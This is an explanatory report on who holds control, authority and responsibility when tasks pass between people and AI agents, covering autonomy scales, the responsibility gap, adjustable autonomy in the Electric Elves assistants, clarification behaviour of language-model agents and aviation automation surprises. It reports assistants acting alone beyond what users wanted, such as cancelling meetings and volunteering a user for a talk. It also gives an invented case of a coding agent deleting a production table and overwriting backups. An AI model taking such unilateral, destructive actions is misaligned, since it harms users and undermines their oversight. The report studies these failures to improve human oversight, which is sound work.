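# Tracking Responsibility When Control Passes Between Humans and AI Agents

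## Control, authority and responsibility at a handover

A handover is any change in who or what controls a task. When people and automated systems work together, handovers can be frequent and very short. For example, a car signals its driver to take the wheel, an autopilot disconnects, or a software engineer switches a coding agent (a program that uses a language model to write code and run commands) from asking permission to acting by itself. Researchers in aviation and driving have studied handovers for decades, largely to learn whether people can take control back safely. Philosophers, lawyers and, more recently, software engineers have taken up the separate question of who is responsible for what happens next. This question is difficult partly because being "in charge" means several things at once, and a handover can transfer some of them without the others.

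Control is the ability to change what happens next, given the time, information and tools at hand. Authority is permission to decide or act, whether or not the holder can use it well. The person responsible for an outcome may be the one who must see to it beforehand or the one who must answer for it afterwards.

Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026), a study of coding agents, takes this definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who calls the questioner a "forum". A forum can be a court or the meeting a company holds after an outage.

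Liability is the legal duty to pay or be punished for a harm, and it does not always require much control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) notes that tort and strict liability require only fairly simple causal control over events, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. So a company can owe damages for a harm even if no court would convict anyone over it.

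When one person does a job by hand, that person holds most of the control, authority and responsibility, and distinguishing between them seems fussy. The distinctions start to matter once part of the job passes to someone else or to an agent. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes a database incident in which the primary data and the recovery copies were in the same reachable domain, so one failure could destroy both. Jarmak points out that a warning in the agent's prompt removes none of its effective capabilities. An agent told to leave the backups alone loses the authority to change them but keeps control over them.

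Authority can also move without anyone telling the party that loses it. In another of Jarmak's cases, a job passes from one automated worker to a second while the first is still running. The first worker has no information about the change and can still send its write to the shared data. A check at the target stops the write by comparing the number attached to the request with the number of the current assignment. An engineer who stays logged in after a shift ends is in much the same position, but there is usually no such check on the engineer's requests.

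A person may become responsible for a system before they have control of it. An engineer who comes on call at six o'clock has a duty to look after the systems from then, but may need another ten minutes to find out what is running on them. People also tend to remain accountable after they hand over control, because they still have to explain what they did while they had it.

### Autonomy levels and kinds of handover

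Engineers usually describe the division of work by autonomy level, which is how much a system may do before a person must decide or approve. The classic ten-level scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of remotely operated underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. At the lowest level the person does the whole job, and at the highest the computer chooses and carries out actions and decides whether to tell anyone. At level five the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. A coding agent's permission prompt works in roughly this way, as the agent asks to take one specific action and waits. At level seven the computer does the job and reports afterwards, which is close to an automatic mode in which the agent acts without asking the user, with or without an automated check on each action.

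SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out a scale of six levels of driving automation, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5). The driver's role is central to the scale. A hazard warning falls outside it because the warning automates none of the driving and leaves the driver's role unchanged.

The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters for responsibility because the duty to watch the road passes from the driver to the system. At Level 2 the car handles both steering and speed, but the driver has to monitor the road and be ready to take over "with or without warning" (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, *LEVELS OF AUTOMATION*). At Level 3 the system performs the entire driving task while it is on, and the driver becomes a "fallback-ready user" (table of roles in Simmons & Simmons, *Level of Driving Automation*). A passenger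 might notice no difference, because the car moves the same way at both levels.

Designers can use scales like these to see who does what while a system stays at one level. The scales are much less informative about how a system moves between levels, and they can give the impression that any gain in the machine's autonomy must reduce the person's control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, arguing that high autonomy can and should go together with human control. Whether it does in a given case depends a good deal on how the system changes levels.

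Some handovers are requested. An automated vehicle may issue a transition demand, a request that a person take over driving, or a driver may press a button to hand the driving to the car. Others happen automatically when a condition is met, as when an autopilot disconnects because its sensors give conflicting readings. Some are accidental, as when a click that approves one thing also changes a setting. Control can also pass from one person to another while the automation keeps running, and the new person then takes over both the task and the machine in its current state. When airline pilots hand over control, one announces the change aloud and the other confirms it, so that each knows who the other believes is in control.

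These kinds of handover overlap, but their differences affect who is responsible afterwards. In a requested handover, the recipient accepts control at a particular moment, and responsibility can attach to that acceptance. In an automatic handover, the only acceptance may have come much earlier, when somebody agreed to the rule or bought the product that contained it. In an accidental handover, nobody accepts the transfer, though somebody may well have been careless.

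### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that nobody is responsible for what some machines do, however carefully these roles are sorted out. The argument starts from the principle, which most people accept, that nobody is responsible for what they could not control. To have control in this sense, a person must know the relevant facts, be able to decide freely, and have alternatives to choose from.

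The principle causes little trouble with a conventional machine because, on this account, the operating manual is a kind of handover. It specifies what the machine will do in normal use, so the operator can predict and direct it. By switching the machine on, the operator accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from its specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. Matthias applies this even to a candle, whose manual is common knowledge. Someone who burns the house down while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

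Matthias describes two versions of an accident involving a vehicle on Mars. In the first, a technician steers the vehicle from Earth, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive and a sandstorm blocking the view, and it falls into a hole. The technician had too little control to be responsible, nobody else was at fault, and society absorbs the cost. In the second, the vehicle steers itself and learns. It stores images of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses them to choose its route. It also falls into a hole, but this time the technician gave no command. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle chose its route partly from data it had gathered after landing. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for this growing class of cases, in which nobody has enough control over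 a machine's actions to assume responsibility for them.

The size of the gap depends on how much of a machine's behavior people must be able to predict to be responsible for it, and Matthias requires a lot. In another of the examples, an elevator that learns traffic patterns one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach an optimum in the long run, but Matthias holds that such statistical knowledge doesn't help assign responsibility for the particular failure.

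That seems too quick, because people routinely answer for foreseeable kinds of harm without having foreseen the particular instance. A dog's owner can be responsible for a bite without having known whom the dog would bite, or when. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, which allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without properly warning of the dangers. It is also unclear why the first Mars crash should count as an ordinary accident and the second as a threat to the moral order, since nobody is to blame for either. The best answer is probably that a society can absorb a few blameless losses, but not the number that could occur if learning machines spread into traffic control, medicine and most other areas of life, as Matthias expects.

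The argument applies to some extent to a coding agent even if the agent doesn't learn during a session as the Mars vehicle does, because neither its maker nor its user can say in advance exactly which commands it will run. Matthias also says that human supervision is impossible in practice when the machine has information the operator lacks, or when it works too fast and with too many variables for anyone to follow in real time. Handovers can create the same problem in a more ordinary way, since the machine may be perfectly predictable to someone other than the person in control when things go wrong.

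### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer the most developed account of how to prevent such gaps. They analyse "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners and many governments in that debate agreed that people had to keep such control over lethal force, but they had no detailed theory of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being "in the loop" is not enough, because a person whose whole task is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. A person who makes a real causal difference still lacks meaningful control if they cannot respond properly under the circumstances or have a false idea of what the system can do.

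The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for actions that come from a decision mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this mechanism to include machines, and derive two necessary conditions.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts about its surroundings, so that its behaviour would change accordingly if either were different. A good record does not establish that a system meets this condition. In one illustration, a classifier learns to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error, but it does so by detecting snow, which is in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It therefore labels a husky in the snow as a wolf. An agent that spared important database tables only because their names happened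 to follow a pattern would have the same defect, and a hundred successful runs might not reveal it.

Tracking leaves open whose reasons count. They may be the operator's, but also a designer's or a legislator's. On this account, an automated car should follow traffic law, and possibly not its driver's idiosyncratic reading of it. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control while it overrides its operator. A system under such control can also be used to do wrong. A commander who knowingly launches an unlawful attack with a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers satisfies both conditions and is plainly culpable.

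Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. They need not have this understanding at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be incapable of control at the time of the crash and still be responsible, because responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. Likewise, a pilot who skips a preflight check and later finds that the aircraft's systems leave no way to avoid a collision may answer for skipping the check. If the pilot was not at fault, responsibility may trace to people upstream. Designers have an obligation not to make such checks unduly difficult.

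Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that the same person understand what a system can do and accept responsibility for its use. This requirement is the part of their account that bears most directly on handovers. They imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Together they have all the necessary knowledge, but a responsibility gap remains because nobody meets both conditions. Such a gap can arise even if the machine has learned nothing and behaves as its makers expected.

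The account gives necessary conditions but no rule for dividing responsibility among several people who each meet them. People can also agree on the tracking condition and still dispute whose reasons were relevant. Finally, the account is mainly a theory of design, whereas a handover can cause the conditions to stop holding within minutes, even though the software hasn't changed.

### An invented example

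The following case is invented. Dana is a software engineer, and Lee is the engineer on call at the same company. (The permission modes of real products differ in detail and come up in the section on agentic coding.)

| Time | Event | Kind of handover |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Dana gives a coding agent a database clean-up, with a permission prompt for every action. | Requested |
| 14:10 | Dana approves the agent's plan and switches to automatic mode. | Requested |
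| 14:41 | After three blocked actions, the tool returns to permission prompts. | Automatic |
| 14:42 | After four seconds, Dana approves the deletion of a table that she takes for a test copy. It is the production table. Her approval silently restores automatic mode. | Accidental, as regards the mode |
| 14:50 | Lee takes over the session. Nobody tells Lee the mode. | Person to person |
| 14:55 | The agent overwrites the only recent backup. | None |

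Who had control, authority and responsibility at each of these times?

At 14:00 Dana can refuse any action, so she seems to have control, authority and responsibility, provided she understands the commands well enough to know what she is refusing. At 14:10 she gives the agent authority to proceed. That authority may cover only the steps in the plan, or it may cover anything the agent does to carry them out. She could still interrupt the agent, but it is unclear whether that counts as control if she is not watching.

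When the prompts return at 14:41, Dana regains the power to approve or refuse, after 31 minutes in which she may have followed none of the work. A minute later she approves a request in four seconds, though she is free to refuse and nothing forces her to answer that quickly. If the prompt showed her which database the table was in, her mistake looks like carelessness, but if it did not, she may have been closer to the person pressing a button when a light comes on. The log will show an approval under her name either way, and as Farrag and Saber observe of approvals in code review, the entry does not record what the person understood.

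Dana authorised one deletion, but she did not know she had changed the agent's mode. Did she authorise everything that followed from that change? Who was responsible for watching the agent from 14:42 to 14:50, when she had reason to think it would stop and ask?

Lee had the session from 14:50 and, presumably, the duty to look after it. Lee could have stopped the agent at any moment in the next five minutes, but would have needed a reason to. It is unclear whether Lee should have asked about the mode or Dana should have mentioned it, and Dana would have given the wrong answer. Someone at the vendor knew that one approval would restore automatic mode, but may never have thought they would have to answer for a customer's lost data. Someone at the company left the only recent backup where the agent could write to it. Lee might still be blamed for being nearest, or Dana because her name is on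 the approval. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who absorbs blame in this way a moral crumple zone. It is also unclear whether, at 14:55, any one of these people both understood what the agent could do and knew they would have to answer for it. If nobody did, responsibility might trace back to 14:10, when Dana chose to let the agent run.

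## How an agent decides when to pass control

In the invented example, the coding tool returned control to Dana at 14:41 because it had just blocked three actions. That rule ignored whether Dana was at her desk, how long she might need to answer, and how a delay would affect anybody else. Adjustable autonomy is a system's ability to change its autonomy level while it works, and the main research problem is deciding whether and when to pass control to somebody else. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) treat this as a question of expected benefits and drawbacks, a view they reached after a simpler approach failed in their own office.

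### The Electric Elves

Electric Elves was a system of software assistants at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each user had an assistant, called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user to give a talk, order lunch and post the user's whereabouts on a web page. Its most frequent and most difficult decision was whether the user would get to a meeting on time. The user could usually judge this better than Friday, but asking interrupted the user, and the other attendees might have to wait until the user replied.

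The early version of Friday learned from its user's past choices, building one set of rules for what to do and another for when to ask. When those rules called for asking, Friday asked its user and waited indefinitely, leaving colleagues in a meeting room without an answer. The researchers therefore had Friday act alone if it got no reply within five minutes.

This helped, but the system still made some dramatic mistakes once it was running around the clock. Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples, and once volunteered Tambe for a presentation that Tambe was unwilling to give. Another Friday was applying its rule correctly when it postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

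Friday passed control in the same way for every decision. A five-minute limit may be sensible for a decision that hardly matters, but it is a poor one for cancelling a meeting. Friday also chose each step without looking ahead, so it could not work out that one long postponement would annoy people less than 50 short ones.

### Strategies and their expected value

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single transfer with a transfer-of-control strategy, a conditional sequence of steps that the agent follows until somebody makes the decision. Some steps give the decision to a person or an agent, usually for a limited time. Others change what the team has agreed to, most often by moving a deadline. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides. D stands for a change of deadline. Under the strategy HDHA, an agent scheduling a meeting asks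 the human, postpones the meeting if there is no reply, gives the human more time, and finally decides alone.

To compare strategies, the agent needs estimates of four things: how good each party's decision is likely to be, how likely a reply is at each moment, how much waiting costs, and what it costs to move the deadline. The quality of a decision takes in both the chance of a mistake and the harm that the mistake would do. If quality stays constant, the expected utility of asking a human and taking the decision back at time T is:

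EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) [Q_H − W(t)] dt + P(no reply by T) × [Q_A − W(T)]

Here p(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, Q_H and Q_A are the values of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) is the loss from waiting until t. The integral covers the cases where the human replies in time, and the other term covers those where the agent decides.

No strategy is best in every setting. The agent should take the decision back if the expected harm from waiting longer comes to outweigh the expected benefit of the human's better judgement. If delay does harm at a steady rate and a reply is equally likely in any minute, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting indefinitely, because the expected harm and benefit of waiting further are the same after an hour as they were at the start.

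### How long to wait

Suppose the human's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 6. Replies arrive at a constant rate of 0.2 a minute, so the average reply takes five minutes. Waiting t minutes reduces the value of the outcome by 0.05t², so the first minute reduces it by 0.05 and the tenth by 0.95.

A reply gains the agent 10 − 6 = 4 points over deciding alone. Replies arrive at a rate of 0.2 a minute, so waiting gains an expected 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points a minute. After t minutes, waiting also loses 0.1t points a minute, which reaches 0.8 when t is 8. The agent should therefore wait up to eight minutes for a reply and then act alone.

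The human will have replied by then in about 80% of cases. The strategy has an expected value of 8.0, compared with 6 for acting at once and 7.5 for waiting indefinitely. The cut-off moves in proportion to the reply rate:

| Average reply time | Replies per minute | Act alone after | Chance of a reply by then | Expected value | Value of waiting indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.5 | 20 minutes | over 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
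| 5 minutes | 0.2 | 8 minutes | 80% | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| 10 minutes | 0.1 | 4 minutes | 33% | 6.7 | 0 |
| 20 minutes | 0.05 | 2 minutes | 10% | 6.2 | −30 |

The agent should wait longest for the people who reply fastest, because each minute spent waiting for a slow replier is less likely to bring a reply. Scerri and colleagues put the average reply time at an hour when Friday reached its user on a Palm organiser. With the other numbers unchanged, the agent should stop waiting after 40 seconds, by which point it has about a 1% chance of having had a reply. Even a tiny penalty for interrupting the user would then make it better not to ask.

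The same arithmetic shows how large a penalty the agent should accept for moving the deadline. If the agent can postpone the meeting after eight minutes, the penalty for waiting starts again from zero. A fresh wait is then worth 8.0 and acting alone is worth 6, so the agent should accept a penalty of up to 2 points for postponing. Eight minutes later the calculation gives the same result, so an agent that ignored its colleagues' growing annoyance could keep postponing forever, much as the early Friday did. Scerri and colleagues dealt with this by making the penalty for postponing depend on how many times a meeting had already moved, and by making it infinite for a fourth postponement.

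### Electric Elves in use

In an office, the numbers change as the user moves around, so Scerri and colleagues had Friday choose its strategy with a Markov decision process. This model lists the possible states of a situation, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each other state, and the rewards and penalties. A standard algorithm then finds the action with the highest expected total reward in each state. The resulting table of states and actions is called a policy, and a strategy is the path the agent ends up taking through it.

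For a meeting, there were about 2,800 states, covering details such as the time, the user's location and whether the user had replied. Under one policy, Friday would ask the user and wait if there was no reply. In one of the states that could follow, it would then postpone the meeting by 15 minutes on its own authority.

When the researchers increased the weight given to colleagues' waiting time, the number of states in which Friday asked its user rose and then fell. At low weights, Friday's mistakes did little harm, so it decided alone. At very high weights, waiting for a slow reply was too risky, so Friday again decided alone, even though its judgement was poor. This behaviour is correct under the model's assumptions, but it would probably surprise a user who expected Friday to ask about anything important.

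Users could overrule this reasoning in advance. Some forbade Friday from moving meetings into lunchtime, and some forbade it from acting alone in certain situations. The algorithm treated these constraints as absolute and looked for the best policy that satisfied them.

From June to December 2000, ten people used the system heavily, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. About half of most users' meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of the postponements by itself. The agents also ran seven auctions to choose presenters for research meetings, and picked the presenter without human help in five of them. None of the earlier disasters happened again, and Friday's remaining mistakes were mostly about as minor as asking a few minutes too soon.

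This evidence is encouraging but fairly thin. The users included the system's designers, there was no comparison group, and the strongest result is that errors the designers already knew about did not occur. Some of the calculations also depend heavily on the assumption that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially. For a small meeting with the user in the office, asking and then acting scores 41.9, acting alone scores 14.8, and asking and waiting indefinitely scores −277. Slower growth would narrow those gaps. A fixed transfer can also work well when circumstances are stable. Scerri and colleagues found that conditions varied so little between auctions that three lines of code, using one fixed strategy, closed them at nearly the same times as the full decision process.

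People adapted to the agents as well. Some users started arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

A later project had to share a few people among many drones. In *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (2004), Scerri, Sycara and Tambe put the strategy into a mobile software agent that moves around the team and either gets a decision from a person or makes one itself.

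### Triggers in current work

Many designs use triggers, which are simpler than planned strategies. A trigger is a measurable condition that starts a transfer as soon as it holds. *World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems* (Markaj, Jobs and Gehlhoff, 2026) proposes a set of triggers for sites where driverless vehicles work alongside conveyors, cranes and manual stations. The paper uses "responsibility" mostly for what this report calls authority, since it determines whose decision counts.

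A central control system has information about the whole site, but some of it may be out of date, while a vehicle's sensors show current conditions over a much smaller area. Markaj and colleagues give authority to whichever has better information for the decision. Authority passes to the vehicle when it comes within a set distance of its target, when the central system's information exceeds a set age, or when the sensor readings differ from that information by more than a set amount. It also passes to the vehicle if the target is manual or only partly automated, because such equipment reports little about its own state. Authority returns to the central system when the interaction ends or the vehicle detects a deadlock. If neither has reliable information, the vehicle stops and waits for clearance.

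Markaj and colleagues simulated two vehicles heading for the same transfer point, which the central system wrongly treated as ready. Without the triggers, both vehicles committed themselves and were deadlocked after 12 seconds. With the triggers, the first vehicle came close enough to take authority at seven seconds. Its sensors corrected the central system's information, the central system held the other vehicle back, and both completed their transfers.

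That is one scenario, and the researchers set its thresholds by hand. They describe calibrating them as the main open problem. Scerri and colleagues' model would derive a threshold from losses and probabilities, as in the eight-minute example. But someone still has to estimate those, and guessing the value of a colleague's minute is not obviously better than guessing how old is too old.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an approach in which a model defers when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. Under this rule, an unsure model does not always defer, because the expert may be just as unsure. *PACT* (2026), which concerns robots that assist people, includes a version in which the robot asks if the estimated probability that it should ask exceeds the penalty for asking divided by the penalty for an error. If an error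 is ten times as bad as an interruption, the robot asks when that probability is above 10%. Neither rule, in this form, accounts for the chance that nobody replies.

### When language-model agents ask

If an agent keeps working while it is unsure, the answer it needs may also lose value. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly this happens, using 84 task variants that each lacked some information. The missing information was supplied at a fixed point in the agent's work, whether or not the agent would have asked for it.

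On a benchmark of tool use, agents that never learned the missing part of their goal succeeded at least once in three attempts in 40% of cases. The success rate was 78% when the information arrived a tenth of the way through the task and 50% when it arrived three tenths of the way through. By seven tenths, it made no difference. Information about missing inputs, such as which data source to use, stayed useful until about halfway. In the worked example, the human's decision was worth 10 however late it came. If the agent keeps working while it waits, the decision should become less valuable over time, so the agent should give up waiting sooner.

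Gulati and colleagues found mixed results on whether late clarifications help an agent. On code-repair tasks, learning about a missing constraint nine tenths of the way through still raised the success rate from 56% to 68%, although they state that a clarification after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than none at all.

Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide for themselves when to ask questions, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at about the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When the task was missing its goal, these questions came far too late. Gulati and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as over-asking, which is debatable because every task lacked some information, although in some tasks the gap was harmless.

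*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) found a bigger problem in how agents decide whether to ask at all. Models that passed 75–89% of tasks with complete information passed only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask for what was missing. This skill seems trainable. A 32-billion-parameter model got better at both asking and finishing tasks after training that rewarded it for asking the right questions and avoiding needless ones, and the gains carried over to other kinds of task. Newer models have since overtaken those tested in both studies, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

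TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls are to do with software engineering* reports that, in ordinary use, Claude pauses for clarification more often than people interrupt it and asks roughly twice as many questions on complex tasks as on simple ones. These frequencies don't show whether Claude asks at the right moments.

When one person runs several agents at once, the agents' questions compete for that person's attention. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can search records for a missing answer, work on other parts of the task, or ask the person they share. An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, since it can keep working while it waits, but one with nothing else to do may be better off searching first.

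Wang and colleagues also show that no rule that ranks questions by looking at each task alone can be right in general. In their example, task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first, because A's answer will probably turn up in the records, leaving the person free for the third task. Their policy estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. Across 864 simulated cases, its cost was on average 0.07% higher than that of the best possible policy, and 18–31% lower than those of three simple rules for when to ask.

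They then had language-model agents carry out procurement tasks. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, the policy saved 11% compared with one that ignored the competition for attention. That figure is rough because it comes from ten sets of tasks with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. When the person was always available and searching was expensive, the two policies cost exactly the same.

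In this model, a question stays open until the person answers it or the agent finds the answer and withdraws the question. The agent never acts on a guess, so nobody has to be held responsible for a time-out. Real agents often guess, and Wang and colleagues list this among the limits of their work.

### Acceptance and time-outs

These methods are designed to find the best decision-maker, but most can't represent whether that person has taken the decision on. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not know whether the recipient is aware of the transfer, for example if the request went by email. Their model still treats the user as in control from the moment of the transfer. In the terms used here, the user gains authority at that moment, but has no control and can hardly have accepted the transfer before reading the message.

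An expected-utility model can account for part of this. Suppose that, in the worked example, there is a 30% chance that the request never reaches the human. Silence is then evidence that the request didn't arrive, and the agent should stop waiting after about four minutes instead of eight. If a receipt told the agent immediately whether the request had arrived, the agent could wait the full eight minutes if it had and act at once if it hadn't, which would raise the expected value from about 7.0 to 7.4. A receipt is therefore useful even to a designer who cares only about decision quality. It is still weaker than acceptance, because a person can read a request and assume that a colleague is dealing with it.

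Markaj and colleagues come closer, since each of their transfers ends with an acknowledgment. They even have a separate category for deadlocks that occur after one party has offered authority and before the other has acknowledged it. Both parties are software, however. An acknowledgment can commit a vehicle to acting on its new authority, but the vehicle can't be made to explain itself afterwards, whereas pilots who confirm a handover aloud know they may have to.

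Responsibility is harder to assign when control passes because of a time-out. In the worked example, the agent acts alone in one case out of five, and its decisions are worse on average than the human's would have been. One of these decisions will eventually go badly, as happened when Pynadath's Friday cancelled the research meeting. The model counts the loss to the team but doesn't assign it to anyone. The user who failed to reply may not have known that five minutes of silence could cancel a meeting. Whoever chose the five minutes could have foreseen that people leave their desks. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, that designer looks like the better candidate for responsibility, provided they understood that they might have to answer for the choice. Someone would still have to justify the cut-off, and showing that it was the best on average would be a reasonable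 defence.

The constraints in Electric Elves suggest one partial remedy. A user who forbids Friday to act alone while the user is in the office has more or less agreed in advance to make those decisions. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also gives the person a choice, whereas Scerri and colleagues model only the probability that the person replies. In the game, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, while the person chooses whether to trust or oversee. But the person can't override an agent that has chosen to act, so a person who chose to oversee may have had no control over the result.

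*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as including the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. Delegating a task therefore takes more than choosing who decides, though the definition can't show whether a particular person has accepted a particular task. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, recommend transfer-of-control models for today's agents but warn that connecting agents and tools doesn't establish who is responsible for a subtask. They add that passing a problem to a person achieves little if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to deal with it. They propose that the software coordinating the agents track responsibilities and outstanding commitments as well as the state of the work. The software could then show that nobody had yet accepted a request, and leave it with the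 sender until somebody did.

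## How people lose track of what automation is doing

A person can accept control of a system and still be wrong about what it is going to do. Aviation researchers use the term "automation surprise" for cases where automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. These surprises complicate responsibility because the operator usually has authority over the system, and often the means to stop it, but sees no reason to do so until something visibly goes wrong.

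### How a surprise develops

Modern airliners have many modes, settings that change what the automation does by itself and how it interprets the pilots' instructions. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, trace automation surprises to a gap between what a crew thinks the automation is set to do and what it is actually set to do. This may happen because the automation changes mode by itself, for example on reaching a target altitude, or because it is still following an instruction that the crew has forgotten. The display may mark a mode change with only a few letters. If the crew misses them, their next action will suit the previous mode. Crews usually discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays, which can leave too little time to recover.

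An Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. Sarter and Woods (1993) reconstruct the rough sequence of events in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. When the aircraft came within 200 feet of the altitude the pilot had selected, it automatically entered a levelling-off phase. During that phase, selecting a lower altitude also activates a mode called open descent. The pilot selected a lower altitude, probably without realising that the aircraft had entered this phase. In open descent, the engines go to idle, the aircraft maintains its speed by descending, and the automation ignores any altitude limits the crew has programmed. The crew noticed the problem ten seconds before impact, when the engines were at idle and it was too late to recover.

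The crew of a Boeing 737 had a less serious surprise after they forgot to update the cruising altitude in the flight computer. They had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. The aircraft then flew past the point where it should have started down, and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190 before the pilots worked out why. Every system was working as its designers intended, and when the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path.

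### Mode errors, mode awareness and mental models

A mode error is an action that suits one mode but is carried out while the system is in another. Olson's *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (2001) gives the example of an A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew tried to program a descent angle of about three degrees, but in the active mode, their entry set a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute.

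Mode awareness is broader: it means knowing what the automation is doing now and what it will do next. A person with poor mode awareness may never make a mode error, because some automation keeps acting even when the person does nothing. Olson reports that, as automation has taken over direct control of aircraft, pilots take fewer wrong actions but more often fail to act when they should. Unlike a wrong action, a failure to step in may leave no entry in the log for an investigator to find.

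A faulty mental model is a mistaken understanding of how the system works in general. A pilot with one can read the current mode's name correctly and still be wrong about what the mode does. Even a pilot who knows every rule may miss a mode change.

These failures need different remedies. Designers can prevent some mode errors by removing modes or giving each input only one meaning. People with poor mode awareness need indicators they will notice. People with a faulty mental model need training or simpler rules, since a brighter label does little for someone who misunderstands it. Mauro concludes in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* that no single remedy can work for every surprise. In the database example, a clearer indicator would help Dana if she knew that an approval could restore automatic mode but missed the change. If she had never heard of the rule, she might need an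 explanation as well.

Faulty mental models of automation seem to be common even among experienced pilots. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave 202 airline pilots descriptions of events in which properly working automation had surprised a crew, and asked them to explain what had happened. The 178 pilots whose questionnaires were usable all explained the take-off event, and half of them explained each of the other events.

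| What the aircraft did | Likely reason | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Overshot the radio beam leading to the runway | The turn was too sharp for the bank angle the automation allows | 83% |
| Ignored a new altitude and kept climbing | It had already begun to level off at the previous target | 49% |
| Ignored a turn selected just after take-off | It holds the runway's direction up to a certain height | 48% |
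| Failed to join the approach to a new runway | The change left a gap in the programmed route | 29% |
| Missed altitude limits during a programmed descent | Calculations hidden from the pilot determined the descent | 21% |

Most pilots could explain the overshoot, which can also happen when flying by hand. They did worst on events that depended on data and calculations inside the flight computer. Flight experience made no detectable difference, so a pilot with 10,000 hours may understand no better than a newcomer why an aircraft hasn't responded to a runway change. But a questionnaire can't show whether these pilots would have coped in the air, since a pilot may handle a surprise well without being able to explain it.

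### The Sarter and Woods studies

Nadine Sarter and David Woods ran the best-known studies of how pilots keep track of automation. In early work, they surveyed 887 pilots at one airline about the Boeing 737-300's flight management system, which can follow a programmed route and control the aircraft's altitude and speed. Of the 135 who replied, about two thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Twenty-eight reports described mode changes that the pilot had not commanded. Most often, the aircraft's speed was drifting out of range, so the system left the mode that holds a chosen rate of climb or descent, and the rate changed sharply.

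Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those with a story to tell may have been more likely to reply. Sarter and Woods therefore used the reports mainly to find situations to test in a simulator. Twenty pilots each flew a simulated hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor acting as the other pilot and as air traffic control. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in airline service, and six were finishing their training on it. During quiet periods, the researchers asked the pilot what the automation would do next or how he or she would handle some event.

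Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route. The pilots did much worse on unusual events. Just before take-off, each had to say how they would abandon it at 40 knots. At that speed, the pilot must disconnect the autothrottles, which set engine power automatically, or they will push the throttles forward again. Sixteen pilots left out that step. One of the four who included it thought it was just standard procedure and did not know its purpose.

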